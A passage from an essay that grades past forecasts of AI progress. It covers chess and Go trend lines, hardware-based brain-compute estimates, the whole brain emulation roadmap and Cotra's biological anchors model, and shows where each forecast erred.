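The two forecasts that used numbers missed by three and five years, and the crowd's median did just as well. Individual experts were more erratic. Levy's answer in 1989 was twenty years later than his own trend line. Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had said 2000 in the survey, but postponed his date by at least ten years when the match was only four years away. He did so because programs could not tell when an isolated pawn was an asset and when it would tie down their pieces, a problem he had worked on for years without success. He underestimated how far a fast enough search could make up for poor judgement. In January 1988 Kasparov said there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before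 2000, but Deep Thought did so ten months later.

Hsu's two-year forecast was the shortest of these, yet it missed by more than Levy's. Much of the error was in the construction schedule. A project description that Clay Breshears reposted online still gave 1994 as the expected date of a match with the champion. When Deep Blue won, it was examining 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the number planned. Even at that speed, the formula would put it about 320 points above Kasparov, with an expected score of 5.2 out of six, but it scored 3½. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but the result fits the evidence that an extra ply was worth less at the top level of play.

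A forecaster could also have extended the trend in ratings from Deep Thought's official 2552 in the summer of 1990, without considering the machines themselves. At 50 points a year, a program reaches Kasparov's level of about 2900 in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. At 40 points a year, another published estimate, it gets there in 1999. The exact match is partly luck, because Grace worked out her 50 points with hindsight. The spread is small because, at 50 points a year, misjudging the champion's strength by 100 points moves the date by only two years.

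All these errors are measured against the 1997 match. After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that one match win doesn't show that a machine has the higher rating. On the Swedish list, the best program didn't pass the best human until 2006. By that standard, the Edmonton mean of 2005 was only one year early and Levy's trend line was twelve years early. The participants in the 1993 discussion also noticed that the choice of outcome matters. One of them predicted that a computer would win a single game against the champion in 1996 and a match in 2020. Deep Blue won a game in February 1996, in a match it lost, so he had the right year for the game but was 23 years too late for the match.

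People may remember the trend lines because they came close. Nobody has a complete list of the extrapolations of that period, and failed ones would have been easy to forget. But this selection can't explain much of the table. Levy and Newborn published the 1994 projection and the survey answers, including a "never", six years before the match, and Simon and Newell's forecast is famous because it failed. The record supports trend lines over the confident opinions of individual experts, but two numerical forecasts of the same event are too few to establish how reliable trend lines are in general.

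Even shortly before the 1997 match, some experts did not expect Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. A grandmaster writing in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) had expected Kasparov to win easily, though he also thought a human defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007.

### Go

Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They have far more moves to choose from than chess players, and it is much harder to judge who is ahead, so deep search alone achieved little. Players measure differences in strength by the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker side needs for an even game. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though less smoothly than in chess. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap that the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year but did not fall over another three years.

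In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Progress then slowed, and extending the trend again in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought programs would need another decade. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage reports these opinions in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts and thought the claim that "experts" had expected a ten-year wait rested on cherry-picked examples.

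In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games, though he won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Yamashita's extrapolation was off by about a year.

AlphaGo used a new method that added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. Earlier programs mostly relied on this search technique, judging a position by playing out thousands of partly random games from it and counting the wins. One of AlphaGo's networks suggested promising moves, so the search wasted less time on bad ones, and the other estimated the winner from the position alone. DeepMind trained the system on a large collection of human games and then on games against itself. Even with the tree search switched off, AlphaGo was stronger than every existing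 program.

DeepMind also used far more hardware than earlier developers. Brundage could find no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors, although one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. With the same software, the smallest version was rated around 2200 and the largest well over 3000, which is the difference between a good amateur and a professional. On a single graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of another program, Zen, which had just adopted neural networks. Nobody had run the older programs on a comparable cluster, so it is unclear how much of AlphaGo's improvement came from its method and how much from its hardware. Earlier tests suggest that hardware alone would not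 have been enough, since Grace reports that each doubling of computation added fewer rating points than the last.

Brundage thought AlphaGo was less of a leap than it seemed, because the earlier trend came from individuals, pairs and university groups working with modest computers, while DeepMind had fifteen to twenty people and Google's machines. About a year earlier, some game researchers had said that a concerted effort by a company like Google would speed up progress. Much the same had happened in chess, where IBM's special-purpose machine beat the champion nine years before programs on standard hardware passed the best human rating. Extrapolating from past results assumes that spending will also keep following its past trend, but a single company can break that trend by spending more.

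Once AlphaGo existed, extrapolation worked again over a very short horizon. The day before the match with Lee, Brundage started from DeepMind's measurements of how playing strength rose with hardware at two seconds per move, and extrapolated to roughly the thinking time the match would allow. He got a rating of about 3500, which was Lee's level. He warned that additional hardware might bring smaller gains, but he also expected DeepMind to have improved the software since October, and he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

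### What a chess champion was supposed to show

The pioneers cared about chess because they thought it required general intelligence. Claude Shannon, whose 1949 paper on programming a computer to play chess became the basis for later work, hoped that working on the problem would help researchers solve more significant ones. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that chess programs were an indication of progress towards complex and intelligent mechanisms. In the talk with the ten-year forecast, Simon also said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* interprets this passage as optimism about highly general AI within a few decades.

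Their inference was reasonable if a machine had to play chess the way people do. Hsu and colleagues describe an early camp of programmers who wanted machines to play that way, and a rival camp who only wanted to win. The second camp took over in the 1970s, once it was clear that deeper search reliably raised ratings. Chess strength was therefore predictable because of a method that had little to do with human thought. Deep Thought's designers wrote that it "remembers everything but learns nothing", and they said before the match with Kasparov that its result would not reveal whether machines can think.

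AlphaGo did learn, and DeepMind presented its techniques as general. Brundage accepted that they might apply widely, but he distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from methods for building general systems, and saw progress mainly on the first. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee could play only Go. Anyone in 1986 who equated beating the chess champion with human-level AI would have used Levy's graph to predict its arrival in 1994.

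## Brain emulation: extrapolating hardware towards the computing power of the brain

Forecasters could use chess ratings to predict when a computer would beat a champion, but not when human-level AI would arrive. To predict that, some tried to work out when computers would have as much computing power as the human brain.

Their argument starts with an estimate of how many operations a brain performs each second. The forecaster then extrapolates how much computing power a dollar will buy, and finds the year in which a machine of a chosen price reaches the brain's figure:

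T = t₀ + D · log₁₀(B / (P · c))

Here B is the brain's operations per second, P is the price of the machine, and c is the operations per second that a dollar buys in the starting year t₀. D is the number of years a tenfold improvement takes, which is about 3.3 doubling times.

The trend behind this formula is usually called Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. People now use the name more loosely for the falling price of computing. Disk storage and network capacity have followed similar curves.

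Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in B moves the predicted date by only D, or about four to six years at the rates forecasters usually assume. A rough estimate of the brain's power is therefore enough, but even that is hard to get. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, collected published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. The highest includes switching inside the protein tubes that give cells their shape. At 5.6 years for each factor of ten, the predicted dates would span about 90 years.

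### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose function neuroscientists understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

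Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Its chess chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction.

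By his account, computing power at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace, a machine costing about $1,000 would match the brain in the 2020s. He expected the largest supercomputers to do so within a decade, but thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person.

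The forecast for supercomputers came true. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, though floating-point operations aren't quite the same as the general instructions he counted. Cheap machines also came close. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games released in 2022 at $1,599, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second.

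Memory did not keep up with computing speed as Moravec had expected. He estimated that the brain stores the equivalent of 100 terabytes, and he expected computers to continue to have about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, as they had throughout their history. The card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of his estimate for the brain.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. He expected a personal computer to reach this by around 2020. The same graphics card is about 240 times too slow, and using less precise arithmetic narrows the gap without closing it. Kurzweil's forecast missed while Moravec's came close, mostly because Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 200 times higher. Nobody knows which estimate is better,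 so the success of Moravec's hardware forecast doesn't show that he was right about the brain.

### Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them in random order. One volunteer graded all 172, and the others did as many as they could. Predictions that had come true by 2011 counted as correct.

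| Verdict | Share of 531 assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

The volunteers rated statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, which count a statement once for each volunteer who graded it. In a less rigorous exercise, other volunteers were harsher, with 57% false or weakly false. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

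Armstrong and his co-authors found 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they had no baseline forecast to compare it with. They gave only an overall score, which doesn't show whether Kurzweil did better on hardware than on how people would use it. Some of his predictions would be hard to sort into those two groups. For example, he predicted that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. That prediction combines hardware, adoption and a disputed estimate of the brain's capacity.

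Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's exponential trends deserved more trust than his personal judgement, because his high opinion of his own record suggested that he learned little from feedback. They tested the trends by asking whether each would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passed, since they could think of few histories in which technological civilisation survived but computing did not grow exponentially. Kurzweil's broader "law of accelerating returns", which also covers biological evolution, failed because a meteor impact could have delayed evolution by millions of years. The test relies on judgement, and a trend that would have survived past accidents can still run into physical limits or falling demand.

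### A roadmap in three parts

Moravec's figure was for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. Whole brain emulation is a more literal approach, in which researchers would scan a particular brain and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way, for the same internal reasons. They would need to know how the brain's components work and interact, but not how the whole brain produces thought.

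Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides the project into three parts:

- **Scanning.** Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and image them all. The workshop's consensus was that this needs a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
- **Interpretation.** Software traces each neuron through the images, finds its connections and estimates from its appearance how it behaves.
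- **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power to be the easiest part of brain emulation to extrapolate, because businesses and consumers pay for faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. They thought progress in scanning large amounts of brain tissue and inferring a neuron's behaviour from a picture would be the hardest to forecast, because few people outside neuroscience need to do either.

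The computing power the simulation needs depends on its level of detail. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought to quantum physics, and gives computing demands for eight of them.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
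| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where these are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

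(The factors printed for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, which would make its dates four to six years later.)

Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation is feasible only if there is a level below which the details stop mattering, a condition they called scale separation. Computers meet this condition, since someone can emulate their logic without modelling every electron, but turbulent fluids don't, because small disturbances grow into large ones. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough.

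For level 5, the roadmap divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each needs about 1,000 operations per time step, and there are 10,000 steps in a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second

In 2007 a dollar spent on ordinary computers bought about 2.33 million operations per second, so $1 million bought 2.33 × 10¹². The target was 4.3 × 10⁹ times higher, or 9.63 factors of ten. If each factor of ten takes 6.4 years, the gap closes after about 61 years, in 2068.

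The supercomputer date is extrapolated from Roadrunner, which reached 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008. Getting from there to 10²² FLOPS takes 6.99 factors of ten. At 3.7 years per factor, that is just under 26 years, which gives 2033. The column in the roadmap is headed "$1 million", but Roadrunner cost about $100 million. A $1 million machine would need another two factors of ten and would arrive in 2041.

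The hardware date for a single level of detail can be 2033, 2041 or 2068, depending on the budget and on which historical trend continues. Moving from level 4 to level 6 shifts the date by a similar amount, adding 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the other trend.

### Supercomputers since 2008

The June 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers (TOP500, 2026) ranks the Chinese machine LineShine first, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is enough for level 4. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first machine on the list to pass 10¹⁸, in 2022. That was three years after the roadmap's date, and Frontier cost several times as much as Roadrunner.

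The trend was less accurate. If the fastest machine had continued to improve tenfold every 3.7 years after Roadrunner, it would have reached 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS by June 2026, 34 times LineShine's speed. Each tenfold improvement actually took about 5.4 years, and LineShine came nearly six years behind the trend. Sandberg and Bostrom also extrapolated the speed of the 500th-fastest machine, and that projection was more than a hundred times too high. The 500th-fastest machine now runs at 2.857 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

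Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) explains that AI companies are buying so many chips that other customers have trouble getting parts, so the low number doesn't mean that chips have stopped improving. The two largest AI data centres the article mentions together have the computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the two data centres perform about 2 × 10²¹, a fifth of the demand for level 5. But they cost far more than the budgets in the roadmap, and TOP500 measures higher-precision arithmetic.

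Memory is further behind. The roadmap projected that by 2019 $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4, or 12.5 cents a gigabyte, but memory still cost several dollars a gigabyte that year. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reassessed the field 17 years after the roadmap. It concludes that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing speed.

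### Scanning and interpretation

When the roadmap appeared, neuroscientists had a complete wiring map of the nervous system, or connectome, for only one animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They now have several for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish in enough detail to see individual connections, and are correcting the neuron traces that software made from the images.

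The largest advance in mammals is a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex, which the Allen Institute helped to make. It covers about a cubic millimetre and combines the wiring with recordings of activity from the same animal. Moravec puts the human brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, or 1.5 million times as much tissue.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm map of 1986 to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping the 100 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 reassessment, shows the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to $100 billion. This forecast is easy to check and looks ambitious. The cost fell about 165-fold in the four decades after the worm map, and would now have to fall another hundredfold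 in about five years. Much of the remaining cost is labour, because people still have to correct the software's mistakes, and mammal neurons are large and intricate.

Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but little about its chemistry, so a modeller with a wiring map may know that two neurons connect without knowing how strongly one affects the other. Sandberg and Bostrom listed inferring function from structure as one of their main uncertainties and proposed testing it on systems whose behaviour researchers already knew. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe it as an unsolved problem.

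Recording living brains would provide some of the missing information. Researchers can now record about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, and the overall capacity of recording methods has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But no method captures every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time, even in a worm. Several models also tend to fit the same passive recordings equally well, so researchers need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and observe the effects.

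### Simulating a worm or a fly

Models based on the worm's wiring can reproduce some behaviours when connected to a simulated body. Whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Neither is yet a validated emulation. The roadmap suggests a demanding test in which researchers train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

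Hardware can't be holding these projects back. A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom already thought that modest computer clusters could simulate a fly's brain. Large clusters have run networks approaching the size of the human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons. We can infer little from size alone, since one simulation from 2005 had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, but generated the connections at random whenever it needed them.

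The 2025 summary concludes that the main barrier to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected that if people pursued emulation successfully, the most likely constraints on large simulations would be computing power and money for automated scanning facilities. They were partly right about scanning, since larger facilities would produce more data, but they overestimated how much computing power would matter.

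### The slowest part sets the date

Splitting the route to brain emulation into parts has made most of these checks possible. Sarma and colleagues point out that scanning resolution and simulation speed are clearer milestones than scores on ambiguous capability benchmarks. A forecaster whose supercomputer prediction is off by a factor of 34 can learn from the error long before anyone emulates a brain.

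But all the parts have to be ready:

T = max(T_scanning, T_interpretation, T_simulation)

If brain scanning, brain modelling and computing power each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2040, and the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is only 12.5%. The actual figure would probably be higher, because better scans help modellers and better models tell researchers what to scan. It still can't exceed the chance for the least likely part, so a very accurate forecast of computing power can leave the overall date almost unknown. The parts with the best trends are also often the best funded, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

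Brain emulation is also only one possible route to human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that another kind of AI might arrive first, in which case even a correct date for emulation would be too late as a forecast of human-level AI.

The roadmap's hardware tables give the earliest possible year for each level of emulation, assuming that Moore's law continues unchanged. The roadmap doesn't commit to a single date. It concludes that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and it describes itself as a first draft. Sarma and colleagues credit it with a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, but its hardware tables attach no probabilities to their dates. The tables cover only when computers would be fast enough, so the lack of a working worm emulation doesn't contradict them.

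That defence is fair, but it also limits how much credit the roadmap deserves. Nobody can check the condition "if level 5 is enough" until researchers know which level is enough, and that remains one of the field's central open questions. The assumption about Moore's law has been easier to check, and it was too optimistic for supercomputers.

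## The biological anchors model: from training-compute trends to a date

The hardware dates for brain emulation depend on how much computing power it takes to run a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with comparable abilities. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where she worked, had asked her to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her draft combines several short-range trends into one long-range date.

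Cotra's target was a "transformative model", a single AI model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured something that could do almost every task a remote worker can do, which is close to human-level AI. Her date is the first year t in which a developer can afford to train it:

S(t) · c(t) ≥ R(t)

S is what a developer will spend on the largest training run, c is the number of operations (FLOP) a dollar buys, and R is the number of operations needed to train a transformative model. Better algorithms lower R over time. Past data provide trends for spending, hardware prices and algorithms. But nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no data on R's starting value, in 2020, and estimated it from biology.

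### Six guesses at the compute requirement

Each anchor is a different way of estimating how much computation went into "training" the human brain, or would go into training a model like it. The medians and weights below are from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the draft.

| Anchor | Basis | Median need in 2020, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
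| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

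Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low. (Summaries of her draft round some of the medians differently, by up to a factor of ten.)

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra gave it little weight because human designs are rarely as efficient as nature's, and because it implied a substantial chance that a model the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, would already have been transformative. She assumed for the evolution anchor that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

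Most of the weight is on the three neural network anchors. They assume a model that does about as much computation per second as the brain, with as many parameters as a neural network of that kind usually has. The training compute is then

R = F · H · D

F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of data points, which grows with the number of parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is the subjective time needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes about one second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run research projects. The compute is proportional to H, which Cotra considered her largest source of uncertainty.

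### From the requirement to a probability

Cotra expected developers to scale up training quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that. For 2025 she assumed a largest training run of $1 billion, with each dollar buying 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP affordable. From then on:

- Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a fall of about a millionfold.
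- The compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years from 2020, depending on the anchor, and can fall by a factor of 100 to 100,000 in total.

The medium-horizon anchor's requirement, for example, starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, halves every two years and can fall at most a thousandfold, so it reaches its minimum of 3 × 10³¹ in about 2040. By then a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 64 times as much as in 2025, and spending has grown 181-fold to $181 billion. That buys 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 6.5. Developers close the gap in 2043 if spending keeps doubling, or in 2047 if spending stays at $181 billion and only hardware gets cheaper.

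Doing the same for the other anchors gives a rough probability. By 2040 developers can afford the lifetime and short-horizon medians, which have a combined weight of 20%. The genome anchor brings this to 30% a year or two later, and the medium-horizon anchor takes it to 60% in the mid-2040s. Cotra used a spread of values for each anchor instead of a single number, so her probability rises smoothly:

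P(t) = Σ wᵢ · Pr(Rᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) · c(t))

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i. Her full calculation gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published an aggressive version with a median of 2040 and a conservative one with a median of 2090, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

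Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine-learning research, because that would speed up everything else. This less demanding requirement also made short training horizons more plausible, since a model that writes code gets feedback quickly. The 2020 model had given probabilities of about 5% by 2028 and 11% by 2032. In a later forecast, for a considerably weaker milestone, her probabilities for 2028 and the early 2030s were about five times as high.

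### Training compute, spending and hardware

Cotra could have used a much steeper trend. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in 2018, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued that this could not last, partly because of the cost. If hardware prices fall as Cotra assumed, spending has to grow almost ninefold a year to sustain the trend, which would raise the cost of a training run from $10 million to $500 billion in five years.

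Epoch AI later found OpenAI's estimate too aggressive, and found evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published the estimate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and GPT-4, released less than three years later, took about 70 times as much. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-4 would have taken more than 800 times as much. OpenAI's curve fitted the years before 2018 well, but the early budgets were so small that developers could multiply them many times before the cost became a problem.

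Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so it doubles roughly every five months. At that pace, compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, compared with about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate.

Cotra's figures for 2025 match this record well. Two years of fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in spring 2025, close to the 4 × 10²⁶ she thought would be affordable.

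Cotra's forecast of hardware prices was also close. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. If a chip runs for three years at 40% of its peak speed, a dollar buys about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, twice Cotra's figure for 2025, though the cost of electricity and buildings would lower this. In 2022 she decided her 2020 starting price was wrong and raised the number of operations per dollar nearly tenfold. With her growth rate unchanged, that gives almost 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, so by this rough calculation the correction made the forecast worse.

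At the H100's price, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $600 million before overheads, so $1 billion was a good guess for spending. All three forecasts were for narrow targets five years ahead. She also expected a slowdown after 2025, which is harder to judge this soon. Her assumptions about spending and prices imply that affordable compute grows only 1.9-fold a year from then on, far below the recent rate.

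### Algorithmic efficiency

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other main inputs. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models. They found that the best model of 2019 could match the performance of AlexNet, a leading model of 2012, with about 44 times less compute. At that rate, the compute needed halved every 16 months.

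Cotra assumed slower progress because she reasoned that researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but can't directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model that nobody has built. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) suggests why this assumption was wrong. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while advancing the frontier is hard and leaves more room for improvement.

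Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models vary widely. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain over the same period at about 3,360-fold for models trained with 2023 levels of compute, and possibly as little as 20-fold for very small models. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Cotra extrapolated compute and algorithms separately, but if this finding is right, some of the measured algorithmic progress happened because developers were also using more compute.

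Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, C. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k · log(compute) + b

They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe. A rise in b means that developers are getting more capability from the same compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, this means the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k change the estimate substantially. One LLaMA family gave a factor of four and another gave twenty, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

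| Estimate | Applies to | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model, after 2020 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Very small language models | 1.35 times |
| Same | Language models at 2023 scale | 2.3 times |
| Ho's 2024 study | Language models | 2.7 times |
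| Ho and colleagues | Models with the highest capability | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Same | Models with the best algorithms | 9 times (3 to 40) |

Cotra's rate is about right for tiny models. For large language models, it falls within the widest range, but every central estimate is well above it.

### Which error moved the date most

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI systems help with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox regraded Davidson's inputs using newer data from Epoch AI. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox estimated that compute alone was growing that fast and that algorithms were improving threefold a year, so effective compute was growing 10.7-fold. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gave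 2030.

A simplified calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor separates the two errors. It starts from the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP she thought would be affordable in 2025 and omits her limits on spending, hardware and algorithms.

| Yearly growth in compute after 2025 | Yearly gain in algorithms since 2020 | Year the model becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Cotra) | 1.4 times (Cotra) | 2042 |
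| 3.6 times | 1.4 times | 2035 |
| 1.9 times | 3 times | 2032 |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 2030 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by ten years, and correcting the estimate of compute growth brings it forward by seven. The ranking is close, because correcting compute growth alone gives 2033 if compute grows fivefold a year.

Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as the rate of progress. She allowed at most a thousandfold improvement for this anchor. At threefold a year, researchers would reach that limit by 2026 and then have to wait for more money and cheaper chips, as in her original version, so the date would stay at 2043. Crox's correction therefore changes this anchor's date only if the limit is also raised. Gains of more than a thousandfold in the past decade suggest that Cotra set the limit too low, though past gains don't show how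 much improvement is left.

### Disputes about the anchors

More accurate trends can't correct a wrong initial estimate of the training compute required. Cotra based hers partly on a judgment that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In a comment Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of her reference points, which included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

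This is a serious problem for a model that starts its projection in 2020. If Cotra had applied the same estimate to the year 2000, halving it every two years would have made the 2020 requirement a thousand times lower. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

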